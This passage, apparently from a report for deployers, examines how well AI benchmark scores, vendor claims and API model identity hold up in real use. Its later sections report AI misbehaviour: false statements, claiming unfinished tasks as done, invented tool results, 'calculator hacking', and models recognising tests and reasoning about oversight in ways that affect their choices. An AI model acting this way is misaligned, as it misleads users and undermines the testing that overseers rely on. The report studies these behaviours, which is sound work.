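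The effect was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's launch announcement gives Astra a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, confirms that figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but also reports 62.7% for its standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The 99.9% came from a setup ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, in which the software also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

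| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These scores measure how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so 62.7% doesn't mean that it failed 37.3% of the games. In the standard setup, raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score, but with the Provider Adapter it made almost no difference. A deployer who tested effort levels in only one setup would therefore have been misled about the other. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

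OpenAI had found the cause about five weeks before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to a sixth of the previous amount.

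OpenAI argues that its settings are closer to real use, and for its own products they are. ARC Prize also has a good reason to use the standard setup, since it compares models from different companies through one plain interface. But mixing the two in one table causes problems. OpenAI's launch announcement puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, a score OpenAI had reported before it changed the settings. Under the standard setup, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but the announcement doesn't include the 62.7% figure.

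The firm sends one contract at a time, so a feature that preserves reasoning over hundreds of moves might not help it. Smaller differences in how the test is run could matter more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that a score on the same benchmark can shift by more than five points with different testing software, and by one to three points between runs of the same test because models choose their words partly at random. A five-point drop would raise the failure rate of a model that scores 50% only from 50% to 55%, but would more than double that of a model that scores 96%, from 4% to 9%.

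Reporting only the best of several results also inflates published scores. OpenAI states that the scores in Astra's launch announcement are the highest at any effort level. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 4% at each of six effort levels, and the developer tests each level on a different set of 500 cases and reports the best result. On average, the reported failure rate will be about 3%. The bias is smaller if all six runs use the same cases, because their results then tend to rise and fall together, but it doesn't disappear. A deployer that chooses one effort level for all its work also won't get the best level for each task.

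### Leaked and mislabelled cases

A benchmark can also understate how often a model fails on new questions of the same kind. Test questions often end up in the text models learn from (contamination), so a model may remember an answer it couldn't have worked out. If a model has memorised the answers to half of a benchmark and gets that half right, a published failure rate of 4% implies 8% on new questions.

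Concern about this led OpenAI to build a second version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The new version uses flaws that became known in the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, and Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Memorisation might explain part of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. Either way, a deployer should give more weight to the lower figure, because flaws found next month will also be new.

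Wrong reference answers, by contrast, usually make a model's failure rate look higher than it is. If 10 of the 500 contracts in the invented benchmark have wrong reference answers and the model gets those contracts right, 10 of its 20 "errors" are correct extractions, and its true failure rate is 2%. Goh and Mueller found major errors in every public extraction dataset they examined. The better the model, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from the benchmark. Deployers can't assume that contamination and mislabelling cancel out.

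### Forecasting performance on a new task

Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, so a model that does well at mathematics and coding usually does well at science too. A statistician might be able to learn the pattern from thousands of published scores and use it to predict new ones, without reweighting anything by hand. Several groups have tried this, with some impressive results.

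Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table. Two numbers per model, one for general ability and one for what it is relatively good at, explained over 90% of the variation among models where the table was complete. Their method, BenchPress, fills in each blank in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). On this scale, halving a failure rate from 4% to 2% is as big a step as raising a score from 50% to 67%.
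2. It puts all the benchmarks on a common scale, so that each has the same average and spread.
3. It estimates how strong the model is overall and how hard the benchmark is, and adds a correction for how well this model's strengths suit this benchmark.
4. It converts the result back into a percentage.

When the method predicted scores that the researchers had hidden, its median error was 4.6 points. For each of 27 newly released models, it used data from older models and some of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points with five of those scores and 2.57 points with ten. It was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions rated most trustworthy by a separate estimate. The method also put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart.

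This is about as good as statistical prediction gets, but it relies on other models' scores on the target benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least eight. The firm's contracts are a column with no scores in it at all. If the firm had already tested eight models on its own contracts, it might predict the ninth, which would be useful for a company that reviews every new release. Even then, half of the predictions would miss by more than the median, and a typical miss of 4.6 points is larger than the gap between 1% and 5%. (Scores near 100% leave less room for error, so a very good model's prediction would probably be closer.)

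Predictions for individual models can also fail badly. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in many languages and used the results to predict accuracy in a language left out of the calculation. The average difficulty of a language was predictable to 3.2 points, and a particular model's accuracy in it to about 6. But one model, Apertus-70B, scored 23% in English, when the prediction from its size and the language's features was 75%. Language features accounted for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models performed in particular languages, which a firm buying one model also needs to predict.

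### Starting from a description

Other researchers have tried to predict a score without any results from the target task. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, wrote a description of each task without its name or scores, and asked other language models to guess the result. GPT-5's guesses were off by about 15 points on average. Always guessing the average score was off by 21 to 23 points, and seven PhD students given a small sample were off by 19.6. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark a model would score lower on, especially when the gap between the scores was large.

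More recent language models also have some knowledge of the systems they are judging. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system, a few facts about it and up to eight sample questions, and asked what share of a benchmark the system would get right. On 400 cases from benchmarks they had not used in development, the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 13 points, compared with 25 for always guessing 50%. On another 277 cases, it was 17 points, compared with 20. Three leading models ranked 77% to 80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 64% for always ranking the newer system higher.

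Shan and colleagues also found that Claude's estimate, made before any of the system's answers have been graded, is about as accurate as one based on grading four to eight of them. This saves meaningful work for someone screening hundreds of systems, but little for the firm, where a clerk could grade eight contracts in a morning.

Their predictor first pulls Claude's estimate, q, towards one half, using 0.5 + 0.75 × (q − 0.5). It then averages the result with the real graded answers, giving it the weight of four answers. This caution makes sense in the competition they entered, where systems ranged from hopeless to nearly perfect. But the firm is trying to tell a 1% failure rate from a 5% one, and this part of the predictor can't start below 12.5%, because even an estimate of a perfect score becomes a starting prediction of 87.5%.

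Part of Claude's skill may also come from having read about older benchmarks. On eight benchmarks released after its training data ended, it ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than release dates did (90% interval −1 to 6). On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems but only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions, so it is much better at judging which systems are strong than which cases are hard. For a deployer that has already chosen a model, knowing which cases are hard matters more, because reweighting depends on it.

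### Rating the demands of each case

The method closest to the firm's needs predicts success case by case. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, most running from 0 to 5, for rating what a question demands. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual or long the task is. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and, for each model, trained a program to predict the probability of success from the ratings and a measure of how easily the answer could be guessed.

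This might let the firm use published tests to estimate an absolute failure rate for its own mix of contracts. It could rate a sample of them on the same scales, without knowing the right answers, then feed the ratings into the program for its model and average the predicted chances of failure.

Two measures show how well the program predicts the model's success. AUROC is the chance that the program assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the model succeeded.

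| Questions that the program had to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

The firm's contracts are a new benchmark, so the last row applies. An error of four points is small for such varied material, and a firm could use the estimate to learn that its failure rate is nearer 40% than 4%. But the error is as large as the failure rate in the invented benchmark. It is also an average over many benchmarks, so the error on any one of them could be larger. The AUROC probably overstates how well the method would work for the firm, because telling an Olympiad problem from a simple date calculation is easier than picking out the risky contracts among 20,000 similar ones.

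It is harder to predict which questions a stronger model will fail. In an earlier version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of questions hard enough to make such models fail. o1 dates from 2024, and current models fail on even fewer questions. A newer collection also lacks hard questions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated 19,535 benchmark items on a similar set of scales. Few reached level 4 and none reached level 5 on any scale, so there is little evidence about how models perform on the most demanding work.

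All these methods predict absolute levels, but they differ in what they need and how precise they are:

| Method | What it needs | Error in the level | Success at ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Other models' scores on the same benchmark, and some of this model's scores elsewhere | 4.6 points (median) | 92.1% of pairs of models at least five points apart |
| *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* | Results in other languages | About 6 points | Not its aim |
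| Park and colleagues | A description of the task | About 15 points (average) | Better than chance on which part of a benchmark is harder |
| Shan and colleagues | The system's name and a few sample questions | 13 to 17 points (root mean square) | 77% to 80% of pairs of systems |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ratings of each case, and the model's results on rated questions | 4 points on new benchmarks (calibration) | AUROC of 0.75 for individual cases |

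Rankings are more reliable because an error that affects every model equally leaves their order unchanged. If a predictor overestimates every model's score for reading contracts by six points, the best model still ranks first. The firm can use a ranking to decide which three of ten models to try, or whether to test faded scans before standard forms. Park and colleagues compare this to how drug researchers use computer scores to choose which molecules to test in the laboratory.

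## How well do published results hold up in use and after the model changes?

A deployer can also wait until other people have tested a model and compare their results with the developer's. If the results disagree, the published figure may be wrong, or it may be correct for different tasks. Reweighting can adapt the figure to the deployer's tasks only if it was correct for the original ones. A figure that is correct at launch can become outdated when the system behind the model's name changes.

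### Claims that outsiders tested

Hospitals had this problem before language models were in wide use. Epic, which makes software for medical records, sold a program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alarm threshold they examined, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays.

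Epic's figure could still have been correct for the hospitals that supplied its data, because patients and the rules for deciding who had sepsis differ between hospitals. But the staff in Michigan needed alarms that worked on their own patients.

For the 2024 paper *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford team led by Varun Magesh and Faiz Surani put about 200 legal questions to AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The team reported that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of hallucinations. That claim differs from what the team tested, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to, and a lawyer who relies on that sentence still gets the law wrong.

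Some newer results on legal work have held up better. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public tasks of the Legal Agent Benchmark and 10.4% on tasks that Harvey, a legal software company, held back. If Opus 4.8 had memorised the public tasks, it would probably have done worse on the held-back ones.

A claim about coverage can mislead as much as a score can. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe an American emergency call centre that had begun to offer automatic translation of text messages in 55 languages. In September 2025, Court and Downing visited with two colleagues, who tested the system in Arabic and Nepali. It was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most of the area's Nepali speakers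 text in Latin letters, and the colleague who tested the Nepali wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

This was an informal trial by two people, and it produced no error rate. The centre didn't have one either, since its supplier had given it no evaluation data. The centre would have learned very little from even an excellent score on formal Arabic and Devanagari Nepali, because only a tiny share of callers' messages would be in either.

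### Results that others reproduced

Published scores hold up when the second tester copies the first one's setup. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on it and got 81%. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, ran the same model with the same testing software and reasoning effort and got 83%, according to its card for Fable 5. The two scores differ by less than two tasks.

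The results agreed less closely on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Anthropic reported 59.0% without tools for Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, and 49.8% for Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, measured 53% for Fable 5 and more than seven points less for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered the 9% of Fable's tasks that triggered a safeguard. If those tasks were typical, this lowered Fable's score by less than one point, so most of the six-point gap between Mythos and Fable must have another cause. A difference in how the two companies ran the test seems likely, because Artificial Analysis's score for Opus 4.8 was also about four points below Anthropic's. A deployer would still have picked the same model using either company's figures.

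A published figure can also be too low. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 63.4 on the clinicians' version of HealthBench. OpenAI corrected its misconfigured runs in September, and the card now gives 64.7. The correction widened Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

Other published figures moved back and forth. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement from its first two days:

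| Result | First version | Later on launch day | The next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol's score on the new ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, testing software and run, enough to halve or double a 4% failure rate. Sol hallucinated 2.9 times as often as Astra in the first version and 4.7 times as often in the second. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini that the card doesn't give the number of items in this test, so a reader can't tell how much variation to expect.

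OpenAI said it might reverse the change to Sol's ExploitBench score because 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Such a score can be accurate without applying to any product that customers can use. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version of its Llama 4 model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

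### One refusal rate for many kinds of work

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows how far a correct figure can be from the one a particular deployer needs. A request that Fable's filters flag either gets no answer or goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic stated that this switch, called fallback, would occur in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers and Anthropic itself recorded these rates:

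| Work | Share that set off a safeguard |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional tasks | 2% of tasks |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

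The 2% comes from Artificial Analysis, and the last two rows come from *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, which collects testers' complaints. All of these results are compatible with Anthropic's figure. Most people don't ask biology exam questions in their sessions, so the average over all of Anthropic's customers can be below 5% even when a laboratory's rate is close to 100%.

How testers scored refusals made a large difference on some tests and almost none on others. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways. On the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable got 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable had refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable got 55.56% (110 correct answers) and ranked 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

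Deployers face the same choice. Anthropic's own apps fall back automatically and notify the user. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, but a customer can turn fallback on. Suppose the filters flag 5% of the contracts firm's documents, Fable fails on 1% of contracts, and Opus 4.8 fails on 3%. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 handles the flagged contracts and the firm's overall failure rate is 1.1%. With fallback off, the firm gets no answer for 1,000 contracts a month, which its software can send to a clerk for $2 each.

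Testers couldn't always tell which model had answered. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and left no sign of it in the answer, so the people running Agents' Last Exam had to search the logs. They found a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks Fable did alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. (Those rates don't quite fit the reported shares. If Opus 4.8 had taken over 35% of the tasks, the combined rate would be 21.0%, but the testers reported 22.0%.)

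ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have included ARC Prize's private questions. Independent testing therefore depends partly on the developer's terms of service.

### How one name can stand for different systems

Between a customer's request and the answer there are several points at which the system can differ from the one the developer tested:

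1. **The service matches the name to a model.** OpenAI notes that "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT's ordinary chat is slightly different from the version in its API. In January 2026, Together AI, which runs other companies' models for customers, began to send requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different and larger one.
2. **A filter checks the request.** It may refuse the request or send it to another model, as with Fable 5.
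3. **The service adds its own instructions.** In 2025, altered instructions reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.
4. **A router picks a server.** The same model may run on several kinds of chip with different supporting software, and some servers may have the wrong settings.
5. **The server runs the model.** To save money, a provider may use a compressed copy, which stores the model's internal numbers (its weights) less precisely.

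Anthropic had trouble with the last two of these in August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025), drawing on Anthropic's own account, reported that three separate bugs in its routing and supporting software, not heavy demand, made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms, which makes such faults harder to avoid and to find. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unidentified for weeks.

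If the contracts firm's failure rate was normally 1%, and 10% on the affected requests, its overall rate at the peak would have been about 2.4%. On a day with 900 contracts, that would have meant 22 wrong records instead of nine. The firm would not have noticed unless somebody was checking the outputs.

The developer may not notice a decline either. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. It took more than a week to find the bug that discarded the model's reasoning. That bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

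Other changes are deliberate. Fable 5's card originally described a safeguard against people who wanted help building advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model would still answer them, but less well, and that the change was "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the effect would have varied by customer. An even spread would have affected six of the firm's 20,000 contracts, but the firm would probably never have triggered the safeguard. A company that builds systems for training AI models might have triggered it every day.

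Anthropic launched this safeguard, but announced within about a day that a visible switch to Opus 4.8 would replace it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build well because people can probe them for weaknesses, and it had wanted to release the model quickly. An invisible safeguard can also be narrower, with fewer false alarms. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

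Secrecy has some value against people trying to get around a safeguard. But for a deployer, a hidden reduction in quality is worse than a refusal, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like any other. Anyone who measured the model's failure rate on affected work would also have blamed the model for errors the safeguard caused.

### What a fixed version protects

Version pinning is meant to deal with the first item on the list, but customers have had no practical way to check that a provider keeps serving the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, hourly for changes over more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, if changes come at random, an endpoint has about a one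 in five chance of changing within three months after a firm measures its failure rate.

The rate varied a great deal by provider:

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |

Finding no changes at OpenAI is reassuring for its customers, but the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year. The researchers also set a high threshold for counting something as a change, so they may have missed smaller ones. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. Those weights are fixed, but the company that runs such a model chooses the hardware, the software and the degree of compression.

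Pinning a model version doesn't stop the developer from changing the filters. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it would keep making its filters more precise at identifying dangerous requests, so customers could expect the refusal rate to change even if the model didn't, which would make earlier measurements out of date. Pinning wouldn't have prevented the 2025 serving bugs either, because a request for the right version can still reach a badly configured server. A pinned version can also become unavailable, as Fable 5 did for a time when Anthropic withdrew it soon after launch.

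### Testing whether the model is still the same

A customer can't inspect the weights behind an API, but can test whether the outputs still follow the same pattern. These tests compare collections of answers rather than single answers, because an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a commercial API and to a reference copy of the model. If the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain, the API is probably running something different from the reference copy. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), they tested nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models, and about a third of the endpoints didn't match the reference. Compression or different settings can also cause a mismatch, so failing the test doesn't prove that a company cheated.

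The hourly test by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues uses more detailed information. Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these. The test has four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with these log probabilities.
2. Repeat this many times in each of two periods, because the values fluctuate slightly with the load on the server and the chip that handles the request.
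3. For each token i, average the log probability in the earlier period, a₁(i), and in the later one, a₂(i). Then average the differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(i) − a₂(i)|.
4. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and calculate S for each shuffle. If few shuffles give a value as large as the real one, something has changed.

Laboratory trials used 290 altered copies of five small models, some changed by as little as one step of further training. The test distinguished altered copies from originals with an AUROC of 0.915. Running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Repeating a set of 100 algebra questions instead would cost $332 and detect changes slightly less well.

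Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for them by using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between the two tokens. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so only one appears.

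The researchers checked five such prompts three times each. With an exact tie, one prompt gives three identical replies by chance a quarter of the time, but the chance of all five doing so is only about one in 1,000. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, including the Together AI switch, which the company's public changelog confirmed. The eight changes amount to more than two per endpoint per year, well above the rate in the earlier study. However, the endpoints were mostly cheap services, with an average price of $1.20 per million output tokens compared with $50 for Fable 5, so the rate may not apply to the leading developers' own APIs.

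Related tests check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that sends each of five prompts 50 times, which was enough to tell all 16 models studied apart, including models from the same family. Resellers are harder to catch when they substitute another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can detect substitution in 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. The test also stayed within its false-alarm limit at all 26 honest endpoints tried. However, the auditor has to do some of the scoring on their own computer, so the test suits models with public weights better than Claude or GPT.

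These tests cost far less than measuring a change in the failure rate directly. Suppose a firm's chosen model fails on 1% of contracts, and a reseller sends a tenth of the firm's requests to a different model that fails on 5%. The firm's failure rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise by checking outputs, the firm would need to grade about 11,600 contracts before the swap and as many after it, which would cost more than $46,000.

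But an identity test detects only whether something has changed, not whether the failure rate rose, fell or stayed the same. A pass also applies only to the prompts used in the test. The letter "x" would never set off a biology filter, so the hourly test could have found Fable 5 stable while a laboratory's requests were going to Opus 4.8. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

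A customer can't count on an explanation either. In mid-2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about changes they had detected. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A deployer in that position knows its old failure rate may no longer apply and has to run its own contracts through the system again to get a new one.

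## What do developers know that deployers do not?

The providers that wouldn't explain their changes presumably knew what they had changed. Developers also have other information that would help a deployer estimate its failure rate, and they publish little of it:

| What the developer has | What it could tell the contracts firm |
|---|---|
| Production traffic | How often the model fails in real use, for any failure that a grader can recognise from the conversation |
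| Unpublished evaluations | Weak spots that the system card leaves out |
| Results for versions it rejected | How far the failure rate moves after a small change in training |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works out an answer | Whether the model found a due date or guessed it |
| Incident reports | Rare failures that no test has included |
| Customer complaints | Failures that many customers have met and that each took for bad luck |

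Outsiders usually can't judge how useful this information is because they don't have it. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI roughly estimated part of its value by predicting their models' behavior twice, once from private conversations and once from public ones.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how often a new model will misbehave by giving it conversations that people have already had with an older one:

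1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grader (another model, with fixed instructions) count the replies that show each known kind. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

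They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful treatment of a vulnerable user, and most of the other nine involve some form of dishonesty. Here are six of the 20, per 100,000 replies:

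| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
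| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

System cards mostly lack figures like those in the last column. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented a tool's results in about one in 480 replies, three times as often as GPT-5.2. The replayed conversations predicted that increase almost exactly.

The researchers compared their forecasts with results on the hard prompts that OpenAI normally uses to test for harmful content. Across three launches, the real rate of one category of harmful content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Forecasts from replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). In three of the hard prompts' six misses, they showed no change because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism. In another miss, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing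 rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the real rate fell by 44%.

The same data show how hard it would be to convert a score on difficult prompts into a rate for ordinary use. For GPT-5.4:

| Kind of content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 146 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 331 |
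| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |

A deployer that divided every published figure by 100 would estimate a rate for violence about twelve times too high and would expect the model never to help with non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI can calculate the right ratio for each category because it has both columns.

### Where the forecasts failed

The study's main hypothesis was that replaying conversations would give better forecasts than simply assuming a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The results didn't support it. For GPT-5.4, replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives more weight to common misbehaviour, and replay would have had the better average without its poor forecast for the category in the first row of the table of six.

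Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. But a forecaster doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much, and the 92% figure has the same weakness. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 20 times and the hard prompts did so 16 times.

This is mildly encouraging for deployers. A firm that has measured its failure rate with the old model can guess that the new model's rate will be about the same. OpenAI had hundreds of thousands of conversations to replay and still couldn't reliably beat that kind of guess for GPT-5.4.

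The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to running the model through different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users. They checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model, which should reproduce the real rates if the setup matches ChatGPT's. They estimate that with a perfect setup, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed the mismatch.

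The method also can't find very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the study, puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At 20,000 contracts a month, the firm would see a failure that rare about once every ten months. That rate is tolerable if the failure involves a late fee, but much less so if it sends $50,000 to the wrong account.

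### Models can tell when they are being tested

Another advantage of private conversations is that they don't look like tests. The researchers had GPT-5.2 reply to several kinds of material, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from real use or an evaluation. A monitor also checked the model's reasoning for thoughts that someone might be checking or grading it.

| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
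|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Competition mathematics | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| A public programming benchmark | 100% | 29.1% |
| Tests for hidden aims | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |

A model that can recognise a test may still behave normally in it. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The mathematics tests were obviously exams, yet the model hardly ever reasoned about the examiner in them. The tests for hidden aims and cheating are more worrying because the model often reasoned about oversight, and a monitor judged that this reasoning affected the model's decisions more than in replayed conversations.

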